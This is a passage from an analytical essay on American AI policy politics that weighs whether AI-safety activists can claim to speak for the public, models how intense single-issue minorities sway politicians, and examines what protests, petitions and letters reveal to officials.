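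The effect of a real debate is a guess until someone tests it. The Sanders bill would lose its majority if 18 of every 100 voters, a little over a quarter of its supporters, withdrew their support. A shift of that size is quite possible. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning data centers in one's own area fell 19 points, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with safety rules. The institute had not described any drawbacks of the ban.

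### Key's latent opinion

The political scientist V. O. Key thought that politicians worry a good deal about opinions the public does not yet hold. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), he called this latent opinion, meaning how people might react once a decision or an event had their attention and rival politicians had told them whom to blame. A senator who expects voters to be furious about a tax increase may vote against it even if no one has written to her.

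Such a senator can't rely only on today's polls on superintelligence, because she also has to guess how people would feel after the bill took effect. The Associated Press quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated that the president won't regulate AI companies and who regularly uses AI to create assignments. Stewart might welcome a ban when it passes and resent it if a court decided that the provision on precursor characteristics covered the tool she uses. A serious accident could turn many opponents of a ban into supporters.

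Activists who say the public will back them once it understands the danger are predicting how the public will react, and they may be right. A company that says voters will punish anyone who takes away their chatbots is also making a prediction, and neither can cite a majority that exists now.

### Who may speak for the public

People who agree with a group may still not want it to speak for them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin discussed two formal accounts of what makes someone a representative. Under authorization, the people represented gave that person the right to act for them. Under accountability, the representative must answer to them afterwards. A senator is both authorized and accountable, because voters elect her and can remove her. PauseAI is neither in relation to the general public. Its members can quit and its donors can stop giving,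 but most of the people who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast did not help choose its leaders and cannot dismiss them.

Pitkin thought both accounts were incomplete because they leave out what representatives do between being chosen and being judged. She argued that representing people means acting in their interest and being responsive to them. Activists can try to do that without an election, but responsiveness would sometimes require them to change their demands when the public disagreed, which is difficult for a group that exists to win a pause.

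In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward, another political theorist, studied how people come to be seen as representatives. He divided a claim to represent others into five elements. A maker presents a subject as standing for an object, which is a picture of some group. The referent is the actual group, with all its variety, and the audience is the people who are meant to believe the claim. When PauseAI US tells members of Congress that it speaks for a cautious public, it is both the maker and the subject, the cautious public is the object, some 270 million American adults are the referent, and Congress is the audience.

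Saward's distinction between object and referent helps show where a claim goes too far. Public Citizen listed the Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach, under its heading about Americans "demanding" regulation. Those voters had picked one of two answers when a pollster contacted them. Some may be demanding regulation, but the poll did not measure that.

In Saward's view, a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the people it is about accept it over time, in conditions where they could have rejected it. Such acceptance is hard to establish for a claim about the whole public. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI may make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that its speed "doesn't really bother me". If an activist testified that worried Americans want a pause, Opp could write to her senators, say publicly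 that she disagreed or join a group on the other side. But she would first have to hear about the testimony, and most people never would, so their silence would not show that they accepted the claim.

Pollsters could make it easier for people to reject a group's claim to speak for them. They could briefly describe PauseAI or ControlAI and its demands, then ask people whether the group speaks for them on AI, with "no" and "I have never heard of it" among the answers. A group that commissioned such a poll and promised beforehand to publish the result would have a much better claim than one that cites only support for its policies.

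Jane Mansbridge's work offers activists a different defense. Her 2003 article *Rethinking Representation* describes surrogate representation, in which a legislator speaks for people outside his district. Her best-known example is Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts who felt responsible to gay and lesbian people across the country. Since people outside a legislator's district cannot vote him out, Mansbridge asked whether the legislature as a whole gave each important perspective a fair hearing.

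Mansbridge was writing about legislators, but the same test can apply to activists, who had a gap in representation to fill. People who wanted an outright ban on superintelligence had almost nobody in high office to speak for them until September 2026, when Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for one, according to Axios. In AP-NORC's poll that month, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans.

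People who distrust both parties may also distrust activists. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that voters thought, by 54 to 15 percent, that technology chief executives should stay out of politics entirely. Campaigners might not do much better if voters were asked the same question about them. Mansbridge's test also concerns getting a fair hearing, and the 8 percent who think AI is developing too slowly deserve one too.

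### Fear of extinction and other worries

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*. Stewart, the teacher, talked about protecting children and privacy. Both might say that AI is developing too fast, but they might not want the same law.

Polls show a similar mixture. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, Balara (2026) reports that 63 percent of voters think AI hurts privacy and 56 percent think it hurts job creation. Seven in 10 Americans expect it to cut jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their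 biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. That leaves at most 26 percent who could have named extinction, if the pollster offered it as an answer.

People rank extinction much higher as a concern when asked about advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Bryson Gillette asked people to rate reasons not to develop it, they gave the highest ratings to human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. AP-NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about the same share as for protecting workers. Many people evidently worry about losing control of AI as well as about money. But "human control" could also mean having a doctor check an AI's diagnosis, so AP-NORC's result does not show that 8 in 10 fear extinction.

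Suppose 64 of every 100 voters want AI slowed down. Of these, 24 are mainly worried about jobs, 14 about power bills, 10 about children, 8 about privacy and 8 about extinction. A coalition of all five groups can accurately say that 64 percent of voters want AI slowed down, but its members who fear extinction cannot cite that figure as evidence that a majority shares their fear. If Congress funded retraining, made data centers pay for their own electricity, restricted companion chatbots for minors and passed a privacy law, as many as 56 of the 64 might be satisfied, and laboratories could go on developing superintelligence.

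People can support the same policy for different reasons. A pause on training more powerful models might appeal to a truck driver because it would delay automation and to a ratepayer because it would reduce demand for electricity. If both still wanted the pause after learning what it involved, an AI safety coalition could count them toward a majority for it. The pause would do less for parents worried about chatbots their children already use. Before claiming a majority, the coalition should therefore ask its supporters about the specific measure and report their reasons separately.

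### Arguments for and against the activists' claim

The activists have a good case that the public wants AI to develop more slowly and under firmer rules. For more than a year, polls with different sponsors and questions have found majorities in both parties who want this. People who stay quiet may not be content. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," which sounds more like resignation than indifference, and Walker suspected the same of other inactive citizens. When few politicians offer such people what they want, activists help democracy by bringing their wishes to Congress, even if nobody appointed them.

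Opponents of AI safety activists can answer that claims to speak for silent people are too easy to make. In 1969, President Richard Nixon appealed to "the great silent majority" for support on Vietnam while hundreds of thousands marched against the war. An AI lobbyist could similarly argue that people show they want AI by using it, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. That argument would be weak, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to superintelligence. But activists make a similar leap if they treat everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast as a supporter of a ban.

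The difference would matter most in a negotiation. Suppose a senator offered PauseAI US a law requiring safety tests for all advanced models if the group stopped campaigning for a pause. Judging by the AI Policy Institute's survey, most voters would probably want the group to accept. It might refuse because it thinks tests cannot make superintelligence safe, and it might be right, but it could not say it was refusing on the majority's behalf.

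## How a small bloc of single-issue voters moves politicians

A senator may care less about how many people agree with PauseAI than about how many would change their vote over AI. Most people who favor or oppose an AI bill will choose between candidates for other reasons, so she can disappoint them without losing their votes. Single-issue voters will withdraw their support over this bill alone.

Suppose that 70 percent of voters mildly favor a policy and 30 percent oppose it. Two percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would switch their votes to whichever candidate agreed with them, and everyone else ignores the issue. Siding with the supporters then gains a candidate

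70 × 0.02 = 1.4 points,

while siding with the opponents gains

30 × 0.10 = 3.0 points.

If the candidates take different sides and split the remaining voters evenly, the one who sides with the minority wins by 1.6 points. The loser's best response is to oppose the policy too, so both candidates would then reject something that 70 percent of voters want.

The result can turn on small changes:

| Opponents' share of voters | Supporters who would switch | Opponents who would switch | Gain from siding with supporters | Gain from siding with opponents |
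| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 1.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 30% | 2% | 4% | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 15% | 2% | 10% | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

Raising support for the policy from 70 to 80 percent does not save it, because the opponents' bloc is still worth more votes. The policy survives if another 3 in 100 of its existing supporters are persuaded to base their vote on the issue. A campaign that already has majority support may therefore gain more from making its supporters care than from winning new ones.

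### Hill's model

The political scientist Seth Hill turned this reasoning into a theory of elections. In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), he argues that politicians sometimes defy a majority simply because they want votes. To rule out the usual explanations, he assumes that candidates have no policy goals of their own and gain nothing from donations, and that voters know what they want (*Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, 2022).

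Hill (2022) sets out the simplest version in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*. It has two candidates and three voters, two of whom want a policy while the third opposes it. The candidates know which side each voter is on, but not how much the issue matters to each voter compared with everything else about the candidates. Hill gives a lukewarm voter an intensity of 1 and an intense voter some number above 2.

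Other considerations also affect each vote, and the candidates cannot predict them. In one of Hill's examples, an intense voter has an intensity of 6, and the other considerations are equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10. If the candidates disagree about the policy, a voter with intensity β chooses the one who agrees with her with probability

(β + 10)/20.

That is 55 percent for a lukewarm voter and 80 percent for an intense one.

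When both candidates take the same position, each can expect half of the three votes, or 1.5. Suppose that candidate A instead sides with the minority voter, who is intense, while B stays with the two majority voters, who are lukewarm. A can now expect

0.80 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.70 votes.

B can expect only 1.30 and would do better to follow A. But if one of the majority voters were intense too, A would expect 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.45 votes and should have stayed with the majority. In general, A's gain from siding with the minority is

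(β₃ − β₁ − β₂)/20,

where β₃ is the minority voter's intensity and β₁ and β₂ are those of the majority. Siding with the minority wins votes when its intensity is greater than the majority's combined intensity.

Hill's *Model Extensions* (2022) shows that in larger electorates, candidates may side with a minority of any size, but only if its size and intensity together are great enough. If each side's weight is the sum of its members' intensities, members of a 30 percent minority have to care, on average, about 2.3 times as much as members of the majority, and members of a 1 percent minority 99 times as much.

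### How candidates learn who cares

Candidates cannot see how strongly voters care about an issue, so everyone in the minority has a reason to pretend to care strongly. In Hill's model, voters can prove that they care by making a sacrifice, such as volunteering or donating, before the candidates choose their positions.

Suppose that one voter in four is intense, and that getting the minority's policy is worth 1 to a lukewarm minority voter and 6 to an intense one. The minority can get its way only if both majority voters are lukewarm, which has a probability of (3/4)² = 0.5625. If acting means giving up 0.5625, a lukewarm minority voter would not benefit from feigning intensity, because his expected gain is only 0.5625 × 1 = 0.5625. An intense minority voter expects to gain 0.5625 × 6 = 3.375, so she acts, and candidates who see this can infer that she is intense. Intense majority voters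 also have a reason to act, because action by just one of them keeps the majority's policy in place.

Silence is harder to interpret, because people who care intensely may still not act. Hill finds that if intense voters are fairly rare, there can be an equilibrium in which only the minority acts. Intense majority voters don't, because they will probably get their way anyway. If intense voters are common, some of the majority may leave the work to others. Someone who worries about AI but never writes to Congress might not care much, or might be relying on other people to write.

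This logic is less convincing when the group has millions of voters, because a single donation or letter hardly affects what a candidate believes. Hill deals with this by assuming that candidates consider a group intense only if every member acts. That gives each member a reason to take part, but real politicians don't expect a letter from every gun owner in the state.

### Stem cells and guns

*Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (Hill 2022) examines two American cases. For most of the 2000s, federal rules on funding embryonic stem cell research stayed strict, although Hill finds that majorities supported the funding. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, Congress passed no new gun regulations, although large majorities favored them. Hill argues that an intense minority used demanding political action to show how strongly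 it opposed such regulations.

Some independent evidence supports his account of the gun debate. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether, in the six months after the shooting, they had contacted an official about gun policy, given money to a group, signed a petition or posted about it online. According to The Trace, a news site that covers guns, the political scientist Kristin Goss analyzed the answers and found that pro-gun men were the most active.

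Neither case shows that the desire to win votes decided the outcome. Congress twice passed bills to loosen the stem cell rules, and President George W. Bush vetoed both. He issued the second veto in 2007, when he could not run again, and he objected to the research on moral grounds. In April 2013, 54 senators voted for an amendment to expand background checks on gun buyers. It failed because it needed 60 votes, so Senate rules did at least as much to block the majority as senators' fear of gun owners did.

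Hill also tests the theory's assumptions about voters. In *Issues of Intensity Explain Vote Choice* (2022), he uses the 2016 presidential election to argue that issues affect votes much as his model assumes. This is hard to establish because people who already like a candidate may adopt that candidate's views. *Opening Avenues of Costly Action* (Hill, 2022) examines the publicly funded vouchers that Seattle introduced in 2017, which residents could give to candidates for city office. Hill compares what his theory and three others imply about who would take part. The comparison can help explain why citizens act, but not whether politicians respond.

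### Senators near re-election

Better evidence on politicians comes from the Senate, where members serve six-year terms and a third of them face voters every two years. On any bill, some senators are close to the end of their terms and others have years left. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues used this in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (2019) to test whether senators move toward single-issue voters as elections approach. Using lists of important votes from Gun Owners of America, the League of Conservation Voters and the National Right to Life Committee, they compared senators in the last two years of a term with their colleagues, and then compared each senator's votes at different stages of a term.

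| Issue | Votes by individual senators | Change near an election, comparing senators | Change near an election, same senator over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns, 1994–2012 | 1,460 | Democrats 7.0 to 8.5 points more pro-gun | About 10 points |
| Environment, 1971–2012 | 37,277 | Republicans 1.7 to 2.2 points more pro-environment | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Abortion, 1997–2012 | 4,995 | No significant change | No significant change |

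The effect on gun votes is substantial, equal to roughly a sixth to a quarter of the gap between the parties. Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun. The environmental effect is tiny by comparison, and only marginally significant in comparisons of the same senators over time.

Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, illustrates the pattern. He cast 11 of the gun votes in the sample and took the pro-gun side once, in 2008. That vote was the only one of the 11 that fell in the last two years of a term.

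Bouton and colleagues attribute the difference between issues to which side the single-issue voters are on. Gun owners who vote solely on gun policy far outnumber gun-control supporters who do, and committed environmentalists have no equally committed opponents. Abortion has large single-issue blocs on both sides, so a senator who switched sides would lose about as many of these voters as he gained.

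The shifts also appear where electoral pressure should produce them. Democratic senators seeking reelection became 8 to 12 points more pro-gun near the end of their terms, while retiring senators showed no significant change. Senators in very safe seats showed none either, although the estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out a moderate shift. The effect on guns was also limited to states with a pro-gun minority of intermediate size, as estimated from gun magazine subscriptions. A Democrat can ignore a small minority but has to please a very large one throughout her term.

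Democrats in conservative states may instead be moving toward the average voter before an election. Gun magazines also sell better in those states, so the subscription figures cannot fully separate the two explanations. The abortion result counts against this alternative, because senators moving toward the average voter should have shifted on abortion too. Money is not an obvious explanation either, since lobbying spending on guns was only about 2 percent of that on finance or health.

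### Whether a frustrated majority is badly represented

In a VoxEU article, Bouton and co-authors discuss the "gun-control paradox", the puzzle of why Congress resists laws that most citizens favor. They quote Goss's description of gun owners as a "highly motivated, intense minority". Hill thinks that giving way to such a minority can be a sign of good representation, since politicians are responding to the people who care most.

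His model allows a rough check of whether the public as a whole gains. When candidates adopt an intense minority voter's policy, she gains her full intensity, β, and the two lukewarm majority voters lose 1 each. All three voters may also have paid to show that they cared. If fewer than half of voters are intense and each pays the lowest cost that works, these payments average 3 units for every time the minority gets its way. The net gain each time is therefore

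β − 2 − 3 = β − 5.

This is why Hill finds that costly political action raises total welfare only when an intense voter cares more than five times as much as a lukewarm one. Candidates, however, will side with the minority at any intensity above 2. At an intensity of 4, doing so wins them votes but leaves the three voters together 1 unit worse off each time. The majority always does worse than it would if nobody could signal, because it sometimes loses the policy it prefers and sometimes has to take costly action to keep it.

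Kirby Goidel, Nicholas Davis and Keith Gaddie, three political scientists who debated the book with Hill in 2023, admired its construction but doubted that real candidates behave like the ones it describes. Politicians often misjudge what voters want, and they may infer it from the same letters and donations that are supposed to show how strongly voters feel. A senator who receives 5,000 letters against an AI bill may wrongly believe that most of her state opposes it. If she votes no for that reason, she is following what she thinks the majority wants, not weighing how much each side cares.

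The reviewers also asked how to measure intensity well enough to predict which majorities will lose, rather than explain their losses afterward. They wondered whether donating takes as much sacrifice as sending an email, and what to conclude about people who can do neither. They thought Hill did not clearly separate intensity from salience. They also pointed out that institutions cause much of the majorities' frustration, since district lines can give a minority more seats than its numbers warrant, even where nobody feels strongly.

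In his response, Hill stressed that the central result holds even if candidates know every voter's position and intensity. They would still sometimes side with the minority. He conceded that uncertainty about positions could change how people signal, and he said that how politicians link position to intensity is an important empirical question. He also wrote that he does not necessarily consider frustrated majorities good. If the actions people take to signal intensity harm others, as when a protest turns violent, the minority's gain has to be larger to justify them.

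This supports the claim that politicians can frustrate a majority just by seeking votes, but it gives less support to the idea that frustrated majorities are well represented. An observer who sees a senator defy a majority can't tell whether she weighed people's feelings correctly, misread public opinion or followed her own convictions.

### The blocs in AI policy

Most Americans favor some restrictions on AI, so the minority that could block those restrictions may be on the industry's side. In the Data for Progress poll, 68 percent supported the Sanders bill and 25 percent opposed it. To form an equally large bloc, opponents would need to be about 2.7 times as likely as supporters to switch votes over the bill. If 1 percent of supporters and 3 percent of opponents would switch, the supporters' bloc would be 0.68 percentage points and the opponents' 0.75.

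The opponents' bloc could include AI company employees, investors and people whose businesses depend on the technology. Nobody knows how many of them would abandon a candidate over AI. The industry may not need many voters of its own if its election spending can sway other people's votes. Hill deliberately left this effect out of his model.

AI safety activists have an easier task winning general regulation than winning a ban. When most people already want mandatory safety standards, the activists are the intense part of a majority, and they only have to keep the industry's bloc from outweighing theirs. They may be in the minority on a ban. Based on the AI Policy Institute's survey, supporters of a ban would have to be more than three times as likely to vote on the issue as people who prefer standards in order to outweigh them.

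Single-issue voters also have to be willing to vote against a candidate they would otherwise support. In a House district with 300,000 voters, if 1 percent cared mainly about superintelligence, that would be 3,000 people. If half of them already planned to vote for the candidate who agrees with them, and a third of the rest would switch to that candidate, the 500 switched votes would change the margin by 1,000, or about 0.3 percent of the total. That would decide only a very close race. A committed Democrat who marches every weekend but would never vote for a Republican adds nothing to this pressure in a general election, though she may matter in a primary.

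### Signs of AI voters in 2026

The midterms offer little direct evidence that there are many such voters. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the same respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Even the 1 percent probably includes many people who would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

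Other polls from the campaign measured opinions rather than votes. Bryson Gillette found that 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes a poll in which voters considered the AI industry's campaign money more toxic than that of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, but disapproving of a donor is much easier than abandoning one's party.

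Still, a bloc can be influential even when its issue has low salience. Bouton and colleagues note that in 2017 fewer than 2 percent of Gallup's respondents named gun control as the country's most important problem, yet the issue had been swaying Democratic senators for years. Gun owners stood out because politicians believed they would vote on the issue.

A bloc can have influence without any of its members switching sides. If both candidates adopt its position to avoid losing its votes, members have no reason to abandon either one, and a post-election poll will show that the issue hardly mattered. Researchers therefore also need to look at what candidates did before the election. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns, noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.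 Abbott, a Republican, lost, and Shapiro, a Democrat, won. Mamo took their shifts as a sign of public resistance but acknowledged that he had not seen their internal polling. The timing resembles what Bouton and colleagues found in the Senate. But the governors may have been following a broad majority rather than a small bloc, and their shifts concerned data centers, not superintelligence.

Some Democrats tried to find out whether worry about AI could move votes. In late October they launched a $4 million advertising campaign against Republican incumbents in four contested House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). We cannot tell from the results in four districts how much of the vote was due to the ads rather than the candidates, the economy and everything else in the race. A proper test would be to run the ads in randomly chosen areas and compare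 the votes there with those elsewhere.

Voters who wanted to vote based on AI may also have struggled to tell the parties apart. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small advantage on handling AI (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026), while an AP-NORC poll that month put Democrats slightly ahead. Many Republican candidates disagreed with President Trump about AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). A voter who wanted restrictions might therefore have found both candidates sympathetic, or neither.

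The next Congress could provide a better test. Senators whose seats are up in 2028 will be in the last two years of their terms, while those elected in November 2026 will not face voters again until 2032. If voters focused on AI frighten politicians as gun owners have, senators running in 2028 should be more likely than comparable colleagues in their own party to vote the way those voters want. If there are strong blocs on both sides, as on abortion, the two groups of senators should vote alike. They would also vote alike if hardly anyone cast a ballot over AI, so researchers would also need to ask voters whether the issue decides their vote.

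## What protests, petitions and letters tell officials

Senators use the size of rallies, the number of petition signatures and the letters they receive to guess how many of their constituents would base their vote on AI, without waiting for research. The accuracy of that guess depends on how many people would march, sign or write even if AI would not decide their vote.

### Protest as a signal

Marching takes time and sometimes money, and one more marcher hardly ever changes a policy. Someone who wants AI restricted would therefore seem to do best by staying home while others march, which social scientists call the free-rider problem. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, shows that self-interested people may still protest if a political leader treats the size of the crowd as evidence. People in her model have private information about which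 policy is better, and they behave in one of four ways:

- Some extremists protest whatever they know, because they want to manipulate the leader's decision.
- Other extremists stay home whatever they know, because they hope to benefit if the leader decides without good information.
- Apathetic moderates barely prefer one policy to the other, so protesting is not worth the trouble.
- Activist moderates protest only if what they know points toward a change.

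Only the activist moderates' behavior depends on the facts, so the leader tries to estimate how many of them are in the crowd. She subtracts the number of extremists she expected anyway from the size of the crowd, and changes the policy if the remainder exceeds some threshold.

Turnout at a protest is surprising when it goes well beyond the number of people who would have come whatever the facts, so an official who knows nothing about the local activists can't judge it. Suppose a mayor expects 190 regular activists at any AI protest in her city. If 200 people march, about 10 of them are likely to be moderates. In a neighboring city with 20 regulars, 80 people march, so about 60 are moderates. If both mayors would act once 40 moderates turned out, only the second would act, although her crowd is less than half as large.

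Low turnout can be surprising too. In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), the policymaker learns from people who abstain as well as people who act. About two dozen people came to the rally outside Dreamforce in September 2026, the month public attention to AI risk surged. An official who had expected hundreds might conclude that few people in San Francisco were worried enough to give up an afternoon, or that the organizers had advertised the rally badly.

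Lohmann (1997) also studied the fall of East Germany, in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* In 1953, the regime violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people, and no mass demonstrations followed for 36 years. In the fall of 1989, citizens of Leipzig marched on 13 Mondays in a row. More than 300,000 came on November 6, days before the Berlin Wall fell. The regime could not explain away a crowd of that size, whereas a few dozen dissidents would have surprised nobody.

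The same article contains a small model of how turnout depends on what people expect of one another. Ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of taking part that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If everyone with a cost below c joins, the chance that one person's participation decides the result is

36c²(1 − c)⁷,

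because exactly two of the other nine must join. In equilibrium this chance equals c, since a person whose cost is exactly c must be indifferent between joining and staying home. The equation has three solutions in the relevant range: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. The revolt never happens in the first case, succeeds less than 1 percent of the time in the second and succeeds about 57 percent of the time in the third, although people want the same thing and face the same costs in all three. A thin crowd at an AI protest may therefore mean that few people care, or that many care but expect everyone else to stay home.

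### What protesters know

These models assume that people have useful information to pass on. East Germans, for example, knew from experience how the regime treated them. Battaglini (2017) proves that if each citizen's information is too imprecise, petitions and protests cannot pool it, no matter how many informed citizens there are.

AI protests are much better evidence of how many voters care than of whether AI will escape human control. Most people who fear superintelligence learned about it from the same books, videos and news stories, so 1,000 marchers do not give an official 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the danger. But a researcher who has seen unpublished test results knows something that officials don't, and her signature or resignation can inform them about the danger.

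### When protest costs more

Some people give up more than others to attend the same march. A retired engineer may lose an afternoon, while a warehouse worker may lose a day's pay. Gause (2020) argues in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* that legislators who want to be reelected learn more from the worker's protest. If she marches despite losing pay, the issue must matter a great deal to her, and she is likely to remember it on election day.

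Gause matched roll-call votes in the 102nd through 104th Congresses (1991 to 1997) with *New York Times* reports of protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of people who did not protest. They were also more likely to side with low-income, grassroots and racial and ethnic minority protesters than with groups that had more resources. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, Gause (2022) adds that online protests are less effective than protests in person.

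Many of the protesters in the roll-call study had suffered personally from the issues they were protesting about, and some legislators may have voted with them out of conviction. Newspapers also miss many protests, probably including the ones politicians ignored. If the argument carries over to AI, a nurse who gave up a shift to join the October walkout should impress her representative more than a programmer who marches on a Saturday.

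Evidence from other countries is less encouraging for protesters. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) examined almost 40 years of data from four Western democracies and found that public opinion, as measured in surveys, influenced what legislatures paid attention to, but found no general direct effect of protest. On a few domestic issues, such as education, housing and unemployment, protest seemed to amplify concerns the public already had. These findings and Gause's may both be right, because Gause studied how legislators vote on bills that reach them, while Bernardi and colleagues studied which subjects legislatures take up. If so, protest would do little for an AI bill that party leaders never bring to a vote.

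### One thousand letters

A senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that concern about superintelligence is widespread in her state and an 80 percent chance that only a small group cares. In one month, 1,000 people write to ask her to support a ban. Her conclusion should depend on how likely she was to get those letters in each case.

If the writers are newcomers who have never contacted a politician about AI, such a month would be unusual. She puts the chance of it at 60 percent if concern is widespread and 3 percent if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, tells her to multiply her original odds by the ratio of these two chances:

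(20/80) × (60/3) = 5.

The odds are now 5 to 1 that concern is widespread, a probability of 83 percent.

If the letters come from an activist group's mailing list, the group could have produced 1,000 of them in almost any month. She puts the chances at 90 and 85 percent, so the new odds are

(20/80) × (90/85) ≈ 0.26,

or a probability of 21 percent. The same number of letters has moved her by 1 point instead of 63.

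| Who wrote the letters | Chance of this if concern is widespread | Chance of this if only a small group cares | Senator's new estimate that concern is widespread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 newcomers | 60% | 3% | 83% |
| 900 people from the list and 100 newcomers | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000 people, origin unknown | 75% | 44% | 30% |
| 1,000 people from the list | 90% | 85% | 21% |

In the row for letters of unknown origin, the senator considers newcomers and the mailing list equally likely sources. Newcomers lose influence by copying a group's template, because if her staff can't tell them from regulars, 1,000 of them raise her estimate to only 30 percent. All these percentages are invented, and a real senator would have only a rough idea of them, but she should never learn much from letters that would have come anyway.

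ControlAI's experience in Britain fits this reasoning. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the group's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which by themselves won over an estimated 5 to 10 parliamentarians. That is at least 1,000 emails for each parliamentarian won over. By the group's own count, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, although those who agree to a briefing may already be more open to persuasion.

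### The AI campaign's actions by cost and surprise

The table ranks some of the AI campaign's actions from the least to the most demanding for each participant. An action counts as surprising if it would have been unlikely without strong or widespread concern.

| Action | People | Cost to each person | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template letter sent by text message, September 2026 | 645 | Under a minute | Low |
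| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 134,015 | A minute or two | Low for most signers, high for a few |
| Marches outside AI companies' offices, 2025 and 2026 | About 60 to 200 | Several hours | Low to moderate |
| Statement by AI company employees, July 2026 | 1,171 | Possible trouble at work | High |
| Hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices, September 2025 | 3 | Pain and danger to health | High for the act, lower for the people |

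Resistbot's template letter *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* asks senators to cosponsor the Sanders bill, and people sign it by texting a short code. The writer describes being horrified by news she read "today", so anyone who signs in December sends the Senate a reaction to news from September. Officials can infer that a few hundred people like the bill enough to send a text, but they can't infer how long those people will care.

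Far more people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, which is probably more recent, since the list also includes a declaration from March 2026. The institute verifies email addresses and filters out duplicates, so most of the signers are presumably real. But they can live anywhere in the world, and even if all of them were American adults, they would be only about one in 2,000 of the country's adults.

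Officials can learn more from the signers' names than from the number of signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A senator who had dismissed the ban as one party's cause would have to reconsider. The statement's declared purpose is to create "common knowledge" that experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which could matter if worried people take no action because they think they are alone.

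Legislators learn more from a petition if they know where the signers live. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators, asks for a postal code so that it can send each signature to the signer's own representative. But even local signatures can mislead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports more than 25,000 petitions against a federal freeze on state AI laws, over 3,000 of them from the districts of three House Democrats who lead their party's AI commission. That is about 1,000 per district, compared with an average of about 50 elsewhere. The organizers probably recruited hardest where those three members would notice, so the members should not infer that their districts are 20 times as worried as the rest of the country.

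*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has fewer than 1 percent as many signatures as the Statement on Superintelligence, but all are from employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. These people have a financial interest in AI advancing quickly and know things about it that the public does not. They warn of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. However, they ask the US government only to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, so an official who cited them in support of a ban would be going beyond what they signed.

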